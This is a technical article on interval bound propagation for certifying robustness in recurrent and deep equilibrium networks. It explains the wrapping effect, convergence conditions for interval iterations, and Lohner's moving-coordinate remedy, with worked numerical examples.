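# Iterated interval bounds in recurrent and deep equilibrium networks

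## Boxes, recurrent updates and equilibrium layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output when its input varies within a given range. It replaces each value the network computes with a lower and an upper bound, and carries these forward by interval arithmetic. Researchers use it mainly to prove that small changes to an input, such as slight shifts in pixel brightness, cannot change a classifier's answer. On a network with a fixed stack of layers, IBP takes little compute and always finishes, though the bounds may be loose. Recurrent networks and deep equilibrium networks are harder to bound because they apply the same update repeatedly, and the weights in that update determine whether the bounds settle or grow without limit.

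### The rule for one layer

A layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b and applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to each coordinate, so its output is σ(Wx + b). Two common activations are ReLU, which returns max(0, v), and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Both are nondecreasing and have slope at most 1, so if a coordinate of the input to σ shifts by some amount, the same coordinate of the output shifts by at most that amount. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, call functions that limit shifts in this way componentwise non-expansive.

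A box is the set of all vectors x with l ≤ x ≤ u in every coordinate. In the plane it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Storing a box takes two numbers per coordinate, which don't record how the coordinates vary together.

To push a box through Wx + b, look at one output coordinate i, which equals the sum of W_ij x_j over all j, plus b_i. Each term involves a single x_j, so one can minimise the terms one by one. A term with a positive weight is smallest at l_j, and a term with a negative weight is smallest at u_j. Write W⁺ for the matrix W with only its positive entries kept and W⁻ for W with only its negative entries kept, zeros standing in for the rest. Then

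lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Since σ never decreases, applying it to these two vectors gives the lower and upper bounds on the layer's output. The next layer takes the resulting box as its input.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the affine part in terms of the box's centre μ and its radius r, half the width in each coordinate. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of W, so the signs of the weights do not affect the radius. This form needs two matrix multiplications instead of four, and the full computation takes about as much computing as two ordinary passes through the network.

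For example, suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons and two inputs, x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [1, 2]. Before activation, the first neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ and the second computes x₁ + x₂ − 1. The first has a minimum of −2 at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2 and a maximum of 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. The second ranges from 0 to 2. The pre-activation box is therefore [−2, 1] × [0, 2], and ReLU turns it into [0, 1] × [0, 2]. In centre form, the input has centre (0.5, 1.5) and radius (0.5, 0.5), which gives the same pre-activation box, with centre (−0.5, 1) and radius (1.5, 1).

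A bounding method is sound if the set it returns contains every output that some allowed input produces. IBP is sound because, at each layer, if the true values lie in the box going in, they lie in the box coming out. But the final box usually also contains points that no allowed input produces. In the example, the first output reaches 1 only at the input (1, 1), where the second output is also 1, yet the output box includes (1, 0) and (1, 2). For every allowed input, the first output is at most the second, but IBP cannot prove this because the box allows a difference of up to 1 − 0 = 1. Both intervals are as tight as possible, and the loss comes from treating them as independent.

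### The same weights at every step

A recurrent network reads a sequence of inputs x(0), x(1), … and keeps a hidden state h, a vector that it updates at each step:

h(t+1) = σ(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

The matrix W multiplies the old state and U multiplies the new input. W, U and b are the same at every step, so unrolling the network (writing out T steps as T layers) gives a feedforward network of depth T whose layers share the same weights.

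Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks whose output at one step becomes the input at the next. They define the reachable set at step t as the set of all states the network can take at that step, given the allowed inputs and starting states. When the activations are ReLU, they can compute this set exactly. Their representation of the set needs a binary variable for each ReLU unit whose input may have either sign, and these variables accumulate with every step. To keep the computation manageable, they cap the number of binary variables and accept a set that is somewhat too large.

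IBP gives up exactness from the start. It encloses the states in a box at step t, applies the layer rule to that box and the box of allowed inputs, and takes the result as the box for step t+1. If r(t) is the radius of the state box and every input coordinate may move by up to ε, the radius before the activation is

|W| r(t) + |U| ε𝟏

where 𝟏 is the vector of ones. ReLU and tanh cannot increase it, since their slopes never exceed 1, but they need not shrink it either. Any slack in r(t), any width that the true states do not have, goes into the next step together with the real uncertainty, and the same |W| multiplies both.

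A deep feedforward network has this problem too, but it has a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network may run for hundreds of steps, and if |W| stretches slack in some direction, it does so at every step. The wrapping effect, the growth of error from enclosing a tilted or curved set in a box at every step, can therefore make the bounds diverge even when the states do not. Feedback also loosens the bounds of methods tighter than IBP. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, study a verifier that bounds each activation between two straight lines. They describe how the gap between the lines, which is large when a neuron's input may be either positive or negative, returns through the recurrent connections and accumulates, so that the verifier fails to verify sequences that the network classifies robustly.

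Step-by-step propagation introduces further slack when the network receives the same input x at every step and x is known only to lie in some box. The propagation lets x take different values at different steps, so the computed set includes states that no single x could produce. This applies to deep equilibrium networks, which use the same x at every iteration.

### Repeating the update until it stops changing

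Hold the input fixed, then, and apply the update many times. If the states converge, they converge to a vector z that the update leaves alone:

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ), also called an implicit layer, is a network layer whose output is this z. Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced it in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) for sequence data such as text, with more elaborate updates than the one above. They observed that in deep networks that use the same weights in every layer, each further layer changes the state less, and the state approaches a fixed point. So they solved for the fixed point directly instead of stacking layers. Any root-finding algorithm will do, and they used Broyden's method, a relative of Newton's method that avoids computing exact derivatives at every step. Such a network is in a sense infinitely deep, though it stores the weights of only one layer.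 Bai and colleagues trace the idea of training a recurrent network at its fixed point to recurrent backpropagation, a technique from the late 1980s that had mostly been used for small models.

The main attraction is memory. Training a stacked network by the usual method means storing the intermediate values of every layer, because the computation of the gradient runs back through all of them. At a fixed point there is a shortcut. Differentiating z = f(z, θ) with respect to the parameters θ gives

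∂z/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to z at the equilibrium. Nothing in this expression depends on the path by which the solver reached z, so the memory needed does not grow with the number of steps. On WikiText-103, a large language-modelling benchmark, Bai and colleagues compared a 70-layer convolutional network with an equilibrium version of it. Memory fell from 24.7 GB to 3.3 GB, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, went from 29.2 to 29.0. The price was time. The equilibrium version took 2.4 times as long to train and 1.64 times as long to run.

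In the same year El Ghaoui and colleagues arrived at the equation more generally, as a common form for many kinds of neural networks. To write a feedforward network this way, one stacks the states of all its layers into one long vector and places each layer's weights in their own block above the diagonal of a large matrix. The resulting equilibrium equation can be solved by substitution, one block after another. A recurrent network over T steps fits the same form, with the same block W in every position. Matrices without this triangular pattern describe networks with loops, for which the equation can have no solution or several unless the weights meet further conditions.

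Researchers have since applied equilibrium models to images as well as text. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) lists image classification on ImageNet and semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel in an image, among the tasks these models scale to. Interest has revived with looped language models, which run the same block of layers several times before producing a word. *Solve the Loop* (2026) replaces the fixed number of loops with a solver that runs until the state is close enough to equilibrium, and reports that this takes 25–31% less training computation than looped models.

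### What a certificate has to prove

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Given an input x₀ that the classifier labels correctly and a radius ε, the allowed inputs form a box around x₀ in which no coordinate moves by more than ε. For images, a typical radius is 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Certifying x₀ means proving that the correct class scores higher than every other class for every x in the box. A recurrent network has such a box around its input at each time step, and the proof must cover every combination of inputs from these boxes. For an equilibrium layer, the bounds must enclose the equilibrium for every x in the box.

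IBP gives a certificate when the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bounds on all the other scores. Gowal and colleagues improve on this slightly by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of scores, so they bound the difference directly rather than each score separately.

A small equilibrium network from Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, shows how the question can go wrong for a box. Its update is

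z₁ ← ReLU(0.5z₁ − 0.1z₂ + 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)

z₂ ← ReLU(0.1z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)

and it answers "class 1" if z₁ − z₂ is positive at the equilibrium. For the input (0.2, 0.5), starting from zero, the state moves to (0.07, 0.03), then (0.102, 0.052), and settles near (0.123, 0.085). The difference is 0.038, so the answer is class 1. Now let each input coordinate move by up to 0.05 and iterate the box rule. The centre of the box follows the same path as before. The radius, equal in the two coordinates, follows r ← 0.6r + 0.01 and settles at 0.025. The difference z₁ − z₂ can then be anything within 0.05 of 0.038. That range includes negative numbers, so there is no certificate.

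Yet the network assigns class 1 to every input in the box. The arguments of both ReLUs stay positive over the whole box, so one can solve the equation as a linear system, which gives a true difference between about 0.015 and 0.062. The iteration converges, but it adds some of the slack, since it gives a radius of 0.025 and the tightest box around the true equilibria has a radius of about 0.019. Even the tightest box would not prove that the answer is always class 1, because its lower bound on the difference is exactly zero. It pairs the smallest z₁ with the largest z₂, although no single input produces both.

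### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation within the allowed size changes the answer. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs for which an attack, a search for a perturbation that changes the answer, finds none. The most common attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the network's error while keeping it inside the box.

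An attack that fails to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a handwritten eight and a perturbation radius of 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They ran an attack for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an allowed perturbation that the network classified as a two. The true share of robust inputs therefore lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound.

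Accuracy under attack can be far higher than certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at radius 2/255. The first was trained on attacked images. It classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% under attack, but its certified accuracy was about zero because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. The second was trained with an IBP bound as part of its objective. It scored 79.21% on clean images, 68.39% under attack and 65.08% certified. The first network may well be robust on most of the images where the attack failed, but a failed proof does not show whether the network is vulnerable or the verifier is too weak.

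Solving such cases exactly is NP-hard, and hard instances often exceed any reasonable time limit. The practical alternative is to train networks for which quickly computed bounds are tight. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best methods of this kind still rely on IBP, despite its looseness, and that these methods lose clean accuracy in exchange for their guarantees. The loss grows quickly with the radius. At 8/255, the IBP-trained network of Melis and colleagues classified 53.69% of clean images correctly and was certified on 35.84%.

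Published certified accuracies also need careful reading, because they depend on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. A stronger verifier can raise the figure without any change to the weights. Kaulen and colleagues also criticize the common practice of tuning training settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, the trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 were worse in every case.

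## Why boxes grow when the true states do not

Remove the activation from a recurrent network and the update becomes affine:

h(t+1) = W h(t) + U x(t) + b

In this case one can compute exactly how much a box loses, and much of the result carries over to networks with activations. Let w(t) be the widths of the state box at step t, upper bound minus lower bound in each coordinate, and let w(x) be the widths of the input box. Subtracting the lower bound in the layer rule from the upper one multiplies the state's widths by W⁺ − W⁻, which is |W|, so widths follow the same rule as radii:

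w(t+1) = |W| w(t) + |U| w(x)

### Absolute values taken too early

After t steps, the starting box contributes |W|ᵗ w(0) to the width. The true states depend on the start through Wᵗ h(0), so the tightest box around them has a contribution of only |Wᵗ| w(0). This can be smaller because positive and negative products cancel in Wᵗ before the absolute value is taken, while |W|ᵗ removes the signs before multiplying.

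In the long run, repeated multiplication by a matrix grows or shrinks vectors at a rate set by its spectral radius ρ. The spread of the true states therefore shrinks to zero if ρ(W) is below 1, but the width of the box shrinks to zero only if ρ(|W|) is below 1. ρ(|W|) is never smaller than ρ(W), and the two are equal when W has no negative entries, since |W| is then W.

A map of the plane that rotates every point by 45° and then shrinks it by a fifth makes the box grow while the true states shrink. All four entries of its matrix W have absolute value 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566. Each step moves every state 20% closer to the origin, but the sides of a square box grow by 13% because each new width is 0.566 times the sum of the two old ones. After 50 steps, the states are about 1/70,000 of their original size and the box is about 480 times as wide.

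The rotation turns the square onto its corner, and the upright square that encloses it has sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates this larger square, including its corners. In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) gives the growth factor for a rotation by any angle α up to 90° as cos α + sin α, which is largest at 45°. In *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, Kühn (1998) uses the same 45° rotation to show that the growth can be unrelated to the system's stability. Kühn also shows that if one encloses the states at every step in a ball of some fixed norm, the radius exceeds the true one by the factor ‖W‖ᵗ/‖Wᵗ‖, which can also grow exponentially. Boxes with equal sides are a special case, since they are the balls of the maximum norm. One has to tilt the box rather than rescale the coordinates, since multiplying the rows of W by positive numbers and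 dividing the columns by the same numbers leaves ρ(|W|) unchanged.

In higher dimensions the factor is larger. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) consider layers whose weight matrices are random orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections of n-dimensional space), a natural way to initialise a deep network. Each row of such a matrix is a random unit vector, and the absolute values of its entries add up to about √(2n/π), so IBP widens a box with equal sides by about this factor at every layer. The product of several orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the tightest box around the true outputs is wider than the input box by only one such factor, however many layers there are. With n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after ten layers the IBP box is about a billion times as wide as the input box, while the tightest box is only about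 eight times as wide. Krukowski and colleagues draw a new matrix for each layer, but a recurrent network that reuses one matrix does no better, because the spectral radius of |W| always lies between its smallest and largest row sums, both of which are about √(2n/π).

Wrapping can also loosen the bounds when the true system is unstable. Neumaier gives a matrix W with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7), from a differential equation near an unstable equilibrium. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so true errors roughly double at each step. The rows of |W| both sum to 10, so the box grows tenfold at each step.

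### Boxes that map to themselves

If the box settles, it settles at a fixed box, one that the update maps to itself. Numerical analysts studied such boxes long before equilibrium networks existed, because iterating x ← Wx + b is a simple way to solve a system of linear equations, and doing so with intervals gives guaranteed bounds on the solution. According to Mayer and Warnke, in *On the Shape of the Limit of the Total Step Method*, Otto Mayer settled the question of convergence in a thesis of 1968. The boxes converge to the same limit from every starting box if and only if ρ(|W|) is below 1. The limit contains the solution for every allowed b. For the network update, setting w(t+1) = w(t) gives its width directly:

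w* = (I − |W|)⁻¹ |U| w(x)

Even when the iteration converges, its limit can be wider than the range of the true solutions. This happened with the two-neuron equilibrium network of Müller and colleagues, where ρ(|W|) is 0.6. Mayer and Warnke give a more extreme example in which the matrix entries are uncertain too. One entry may lie anywhere in [−1, 1] and another anywhere in [−½, ½], and the added term is the fixed vector (−1, 1). The solutions fill [−4, 0] in the first coordinate and [⅓, 3] in the second, but the iteration converges to [−4, 2] and [−1, 3]. We can therefore no longer tell from the bounds that the second coordinate is positive.

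What if ρ(|W|) is 1 or more? Suppose that every state coordinate influences every other, directly or through intermediate steps (matrix theory calls such a |W| irreducible). Then there is a row vector p with only positive entries such that p|W| = ρp, where ρ stands for ρ(|W|). The width w of a fixed box satisfies w = |W|w + |U|w(x), and multiplying by p gives

(1 − ρ) p·w = p·|U| w(x)

The right side cannot be negative. If ρ is above 1, the left side cannot be positive, so both are zero. The fixed box then has zero width, and it exists only if the inputs add no width. If ρ equals 1, the left side is zero for every w, so the inputs must again add no width. In both cases, no fixed box can exist if uncertainty reaches the state at each step.

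Alefeld and Mayer (2005), in *Enclosing Solutions of Singular Interval Systems Iteratively*, restate Mayer and Warnke's full theorem for ρ(|W|) = 1. If the added term b is a single vector and x = Wx + b has a solution, there are infinitely many fixed boxes, and their widths are all multiples of one positive vector v that satisfies |W|v = v. Arndt and Mayer (2005), in *On the Solutions of the Interval System*, drop the assumption that every coordinate influences every other and give a necessary and sufficient criterion for fixed boxes whenever ρ(|W|) is at least 1.

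At exactly 1, the iteration never removes the uncertainty in the starting box. *On Singular Interval Systems* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2004) gives an example with 25 unknowns. Starting from a single point, the iteration ended in a box of radius about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Starting from [−1, 1] in every coordinate, it ended with radius 1, and starting from [−2, 1], it ended with radius 1.5. The boxes may also stay bounded without converging. If the update multiplies the state by an unknown number in [−1, 0], an interval that starts as [−1, 0] alternates between [0, 1] and [−1, 0] forever.

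### A stable filter with an exploding box

Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, works through a case in which ρ(W) and ρ(|W|) fall on opposite sides of 1. It is a digital filter, a device that smooths a signal by combining recent inputs with its own recent outputs:

x(n) = 1.8 x(n−1) − 0.9 x(n−2) + 0.047 (u(n−2) + u(n−1) + u(n))

Each input u(n) lies between 9.95 and 10.05, x(0) is 0 and x(1) lies between 1 and 1.1. The filter is a linear recurrent network with two neurons, whose state is the last two outputs. Its weight matrix W has rows (0, 1) and (−0.9, 1.8). The eigenvalues of W are 0.9 ± 0.3i, with absolute value √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so the outputs converge up to the small variations in the input. For constant input 10 they approach 1.41/0.1 = 14.1. Removing the minus sign from −0.9 makes the largest eigenvalue 0.9 + √1.71 ≈ 2.208.

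Revol ran the filter once with random inputs from the allowed range and once with intervals.

| Step | Output in the random run | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 9.99 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 117 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.1 × 10³³ |
| 500 | 14.1 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

By step 8 the interval is wider than the output, and from then on the width grows by a factor of about 2.2 per step. It grows because interval arithmetic has to allow for one of the last two outputs being too high by δ while the other is too low by δ, which can put the next output off by 1.8δ + 0.9δ = 2.7δ. If both were too high by δ, the next would be too high by only 1.8δ − 0.9δ = 0.9δ.

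To see how wide the true range is, Revol followed the extreme cases separately. Revol set x(1) to 1 and then to 1.1 while keeping the input as an interval, and the widths still grew rapidly. Knowing the starting point does not help if every step adds a little new uncertainty, because the iteration wraps that too. When Revol also fixed the input at either end of its range, the four resulting runs stayed within about 1% of each other. This works for two uncertain quantities, but Revol notes that the number of endpoint combinations grows exponentially with the dimension.

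Uncertainty can also come from rounding. Neumaier shows that rounding errors grow at the rate ρ(|W|) even when the initial data are exact. If they grow by a factor of 2.2 per step, an error of 10⁻¹⁶, typical of double-precision numbers, passes 1 after about 47 steps. Computing with more digits postpones the blow-up. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) reports that an interval enclosure of a single trajectory under a neural network's control needed at least 163 bits of precision to last 1,000 steps, compared with the 53 bits of double precision. More digits cannot help when the uncertainty is in the input, as it is for an image classifier whose pixels may change.

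### ReLU slows the growth

With ReLU after every update, the width recursion becomes an inequality, because ReLU can shrink an interval but cannot stretch it. The box therefore still settles if ρ(|W|) is below 1. If ρ(|W|) is above 1, ReLU may keep the box bounded or only slow its growth. For example, let a two-neuron network have no bias or input, a matrix W with rows (1.2, −1.44) and (1, −1.2), and an initial state anywhere in the unit square [0, 1]².

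Every true state in the square reaches zero in at most two steps. For a state (a, c), let s = a − 1.2c. The first neuron computes 1.2a − 1.44c = 1.2s, and the second computes s. If s is negative, both outputs are zero. Otherwise the new state is (1.2s, s), and at the next step the first neuron computes 1.2 × 1.2s − 1.44s = 0 and the second computes 1.2s − 1.2s = 0.

In the box computation, the first neuron ranges from −1.44 to 1.2 at the first step and the second from −1.2 to 1, so after ReLU the box is [0, 1.2] × [0, 1]. This is still the tightest possible box, since the true states fill the diagonal segment from (0, 0) to (1.2, 1). At the second step the upper bounds are 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 and 1.2, and at the third they are 1.728 and 1.44. After k steps the upper bound on the first neuron is 1.2ᵏ, which is about 9,100 at step 50. The bounds grow because a box keeps only the range of each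 neuron and loses the fact that the true states lie on a line that W maps to zero.

The spectral radius of |W| is 2.4, so in a linear network with these weights the box would grow by a factor of 2.4 per step. ReLU lowers the rate to 1.2 because it stops the lower bounds at zero. The rule for the upper bound is W⁺u + W⁻l. Once l is zero, the second term vanishes and only the positive weights count:

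u(t+1) = W⁺ u(t)

Here W⁺ has rows (1.2, 0) and (1, 0), and its spectral radius is 1.2. In the lower-bound update, W⁺l + W⁻u, only the negative term W⁻u remains, so the lower bounds stay at zero.

The same reasoning shows that a ReLU box can converge even when ρ(|W|) is above 1. If the rows are instead (0.9, −0.81) and (1, −0.9), ρ(|W|) is 1.8, yet the upper bound on the first neuron is 0.9ᵏ and the box shrinks to a point. Lower bounds after a ReLU are never negative, so W⁻l can only reduce the upper bound. With inputs and a bias, u(t+1) is therefore at most W⁺u(t) plus a constant vector, and the box stays bounded whenever ρ(W⁺) is below 1. It may still fail to converge. For example, the one-neuron update h ← ReLU(1 − 2h) has no positive weight, but starting from 0 it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The true state alternates too, so wrapping is not the cause. The bounds for an equilibrium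 layer must converge, which requires stronger conditions on W.

Clipping roughly halves the growth factor in a network of realistic size, because about half of each row's absolute sum in a random orthogonal matrix comes from positive entries. With 100 neurons and no bias, the factor drops from about 8 to about 4 per step, while the Euclidean length of the true state never grows. Clipping would not help Revol's filter much either. Its outputs in the random run are never negative, so a ReLU would not change them. The lower bound on the output would reach zero at about step 9, and the growth factor would then fall from 2.2 to 1.8, the coefficient of x(n−1).

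### Tanh and sigmoid fill their range

The sigmoid is an S-shaped activation like tanh, but its values lie between 0 and 1. With either function, a box cannot grow beyond the activation's range, though it may still grow to cover nearly all of that range, which makes the bounds useless.

Take the two-neuron network again, with tanh in place of ReLU. Starting anywhere in the square from −1 to 1, the first neuron becomes tanh(1.2s) and the second tanh(s). The next value of s is tanh(1.2s) − 1.2 tanh(s), which is less than 0.2 in absolute value and, for small s, close to −0.176s³. So s collapses very quickly, and after four steps every true state is within a billionth of zero. A box centred at zero stays centred, and its radius r follows

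r(t+1) = tanh(|W| r(t))

Any nonzero initial radius, however small, grows by a factor of about 2.4 per step until tanh flattens. The box settles at about ±0.99 for the first neuron and ±0.97 for the second. These limits depend only on the weights, not on the initial radius. If a classifier computes its scores from such a box, the score bounds cover almost every possible state, so they can prove a decision only when the network would make the same decision for nearly all states.

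The box saturates less when ρ(|W|) is only a little above 1. For the rotation that shrinks by a fifth, ρ(|W|) is 1.13, and with tanh the box settles at ±0.56 even though all true states still tend to zero. With 100 neurons and an orthogonal matrix scaled by 0.9, the row sums of |W| are about 7.2, and a box of radius 0.001 reaches a radius of roughly 0.99 in four steps. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so each step multiplies the width by at most ¼|W|, and the width shrinks to zero whenever ρ(|W|) is below 4.

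### Wrapping and dependency

Interval arithmetic also has a dependency problem, which can occur even without iteration when a variable appears more than once in an expression. *DiffRNN* (2020), which verifies recurrent networks, gives the example of 5x − 4x with x in [−1, 1]. The expression equals x, so it lies in [−1, 1], but subtracting the interval [−4, 4] from [−5, 5] gives [−9, 9]. Simplifying the formula fixes this, as does keeping 5x and 4x as symbols and inserting numbers only at the end.

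A single step of a linear network has no dependency problem, because each state coordinate occurs only once in the formula for each new coordinate. The loss comes from starting the next step from the whole box. If two steps are written as a single formula in the initial state, each initial coordinate occurs several times, and the same loss looks like a dependency problem. Neumaier accordingly treats wrapping as a special form of dependence caused by long chains of nested operations.

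The distinction is still useful for recurrent networks. Suppose that an input of width w(x) enters a linear network at each of t steps. Leaving aside the starting box, the width due to the input is

- |Σ WⁱU| w(x) for the true states, if the input is unknown but the same at every step
- Σ |WⁱU| w(x) for the true states, if the input may change from step to step
- Σ |W|ⁱ|U| w(x) for the box

where i runs from 0 to t − 1. The gap between the first line and the second is dependency, the slack from letting a constant input vary between steps. Between the second line and the third the gap is wrapping. In Revol's filter, with the three input terms of each step counted as one quantity, the first width settles at 0.14, the second at about 0.57, and the third grows without limit. Nearly all the damage there comes from wrapping. For an equilibrium layer both gaps matter.

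A tight box can also fail to certify a robust input without any wrapping. In *Wrapping Effect and Wrapping Function*, Anguelov and Markov (1998) study interval methods for differential equations and prove that the enclosures from a certain class of methods approach a limit. They find no wrapping effect exactly when this limit is the tightest interval enclosure of the solution. By that standard, the tightest box has no wrapping, yet it failed to certify a robust input for the network of Müller and colleagues.

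### From Moore to Lohner

The wrapping effect is as old as interval methods, which Ramon Moore developed in his 1962 thesis and his book *Interval Analysis* (1966). One of their first uses was to compute guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. A solver advances in small time steps, each of which maps the set of possible states to a new set. If the solver encloses the set in a box at every step, the boxes grow as described above. Moore proposed a remedy in a 1965 paper on changing the coordinates automatically as the computation proceeds. Others replaced boxes with ellipsoids or polytopes. Kühn writes that interval methods nevertheless acquired a stigma of exponential overestimation whenever dynamical systems were involved.

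For decades, researchers explained the growth geometrically. Enclosing a rotated box in a new box adds extra points, and the excess grows as this is repeated. In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson (2001) explained it with eigenvalues instead. They treated the interval method as a numerical scheme that can be unstable even when the equation it solves is stable. Comparing ρ(|W|) with ρ(W) follows the same idea.

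In the same volume, Lohner (2001) extended the subject beyond differential equations in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect in the Computation of Error Bounds*. As Revol recounts, Lohner identified the affine iteration x ← Wx + b as the archetype and found it in many other algorithms, including difference equations, automatic differentiation and the solution of triangular linear systems. In one such triangular system, x(k) + x(k−1) + x(k−2) equals a given number between −1 and 1 for every k. Krämer (2008), in *Solving large banded systems of linear equations with componentwise small error bounds*, reports that the solutions stay between −n and n for n unknowns, but that solving for one unknown after another in interval arithmetic fails at n = 41. Each interval's width is the sum of the previous two widths plus a constant, so the widths grow like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about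 1.6 per step.

Lohner's list also includes discrete dynamical systems, x ← f(x), and a recurrent network with a fixed input is one. The 2023 work on neural network controllers had already identified the wrapping effect as the reason its intervals widened, so when Krukowski and colleagues described the effect in 2024 as previously unexplored in neural networks, that was true at most of certifying classifiers. They borrowed their remedies from the older literature, including the moving coordinates Lohner developed for differential equations.

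## Lohner's moving coordinates

Lohner's remedy for wrapping, from a 1988 doctoral thesis, is to enclose the states in a box whose coordinate system changes at every step, so that its sides turn with the states. According to *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026), experts consider this the best technique against the wrapping effect, although its complexity and numerical behaviour remain largely unstudied.

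### One step of the method

The method stores the set of possible states as a centre c, a square matrix B and a vector of radii r. The set contains every point c + Be with |eᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for each coordinate i. The columns of B are the axes of the moving coordinate system, or frame. If B is the identity matrix I, the set is an ordinary box.

To push the set through an update f, one needs to know how f acts on differences between states. The mean-value form supplies this. Moore introduced it into interval methods for differential equations, as Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, recount. Let [J] be a matrix of intervals that contain the partial derivatives of f over the whole set (or over a box around it). Then every state h in the set satisfies

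f(h) ∈ f(c) + [J](h − c)

Since h − c = Be, the new states lie in f(c) + [J]Be. One step of Lohner's method then goes as follows:

1. Compute f(c) and [J].
2. Multiply [J] by B, without yet touching the box of values of e.
3. Factor the midpoint of [J]B as QR, where Q is orthogonal (its columns are perpendicular and have length 1) and R is upper triangular (its entries below the diagonal are zero).
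4. Take f(c) as the new centre, Q as the new frame and |Qᵀ[J]B| r as the new radii. For an interval matrix, the bars mean the largest absolute value that each entry can take.

The order in step 2 matters. Multiplying B by the box first would produce a box along the original axes, and so wrap the set before [J] acts on it. If a fresh input or a rounding error adds a box with radii s, its centre goes into the new centre and |Qᵀ|s into the new radii. In a linear network, [J] is the weight matrix W, so QᵀWB is simply R, and

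r(t+1) = |R| r(t) + |Qᵀ| s

Bounds in the original coordinates at any step are c ± |Q|r. Computing them wraps the set in a box once, but the next step does not use that box, so the excess cannot build up.

### A shrinking rotation

If the earlier 45° rotation shrinks all lengths by a tenth per step instead of a fifth, each entry of W has absolute value 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.636. An ordinary square box then grows by a factor of 1.27 per step, or about 173,000 over 50 steps.

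Tilting the box by a fixed amount does not help. With a fixed orthogonal frame B, the radii grow according to |BᵀWB|. In the plane, B is a rotation or a reflection, so BᵀWB is either W or its transpose, and all its entries still have absolute value 0.636. Revol finds that, for matrices of any size, a fixed orthogonal frame does not change the theoretical bound on the Euclidean norm of the widths.

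The moving frame starts at B = I. The first product, WB, is 0.9 times a rotation by 45°, so Q is the rotation and R is 0.9I. At the second step, WQ is 0.9 times a rotation by 90°, and R is again 0.9I. The radii therefore shrink by a factor of exactly 0.9 at every step, as the true states do, and after 50 steps they are about 1/194 of their original size.

If each coordinate also receives a fresh input between −ε and ε at every step, the input box has radius √2ε in a frame tilted by 45° and radius ε in a frame aligned with the axes. The state's radii therefore follow r ← 0.9r + √2ε and r ← 0.9r + ε in turn, and end up alternating between about 12.2ε in the tilted frame and 12.0ε in the aligned frame. The aligned radius equals that of the tightest box around the true states. An upright box around the tilted square has radius 17ε. The ordinary interval iteration has no limit here.

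The moving frame corrects wrapping but not dependency. If the input is unknown but the same at every step, as in an equilibrium network, the true states settle within 1.86ε of the centre. The method still gives a bound of about 12ε, because it treats the input at each step as a new unknown. A form used by Nedialkov and colleagues can avoid this overestimate. It stores the set as c + Sw + Be, where w ranges over the starting box and S is the product of all the update matrices so far. Only errors that enter later go into the moving box. If we count the constant input as part of the state, w covers it too, and Sw is then exact for a linear network.

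### Why the frame is Q

The simplest choice for the next frame is the product WB itself, which gives the parallelepiped method. The old set then fits the new frame exactly, and its radii do not change. If B starts as I, the frame after t steps is Wᵗ, so a fresh box enters with radii |W⁻ᵗ|s. The columns of Wᵗ usually all turn towards the direction in which W stretches most, so the frame becomes a thin sliver that must be very long to contain even a small fresh box. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) reports that the method works well only if all eigenvalues have the same magnitude, and that breakdown is the rule rather than the exception.

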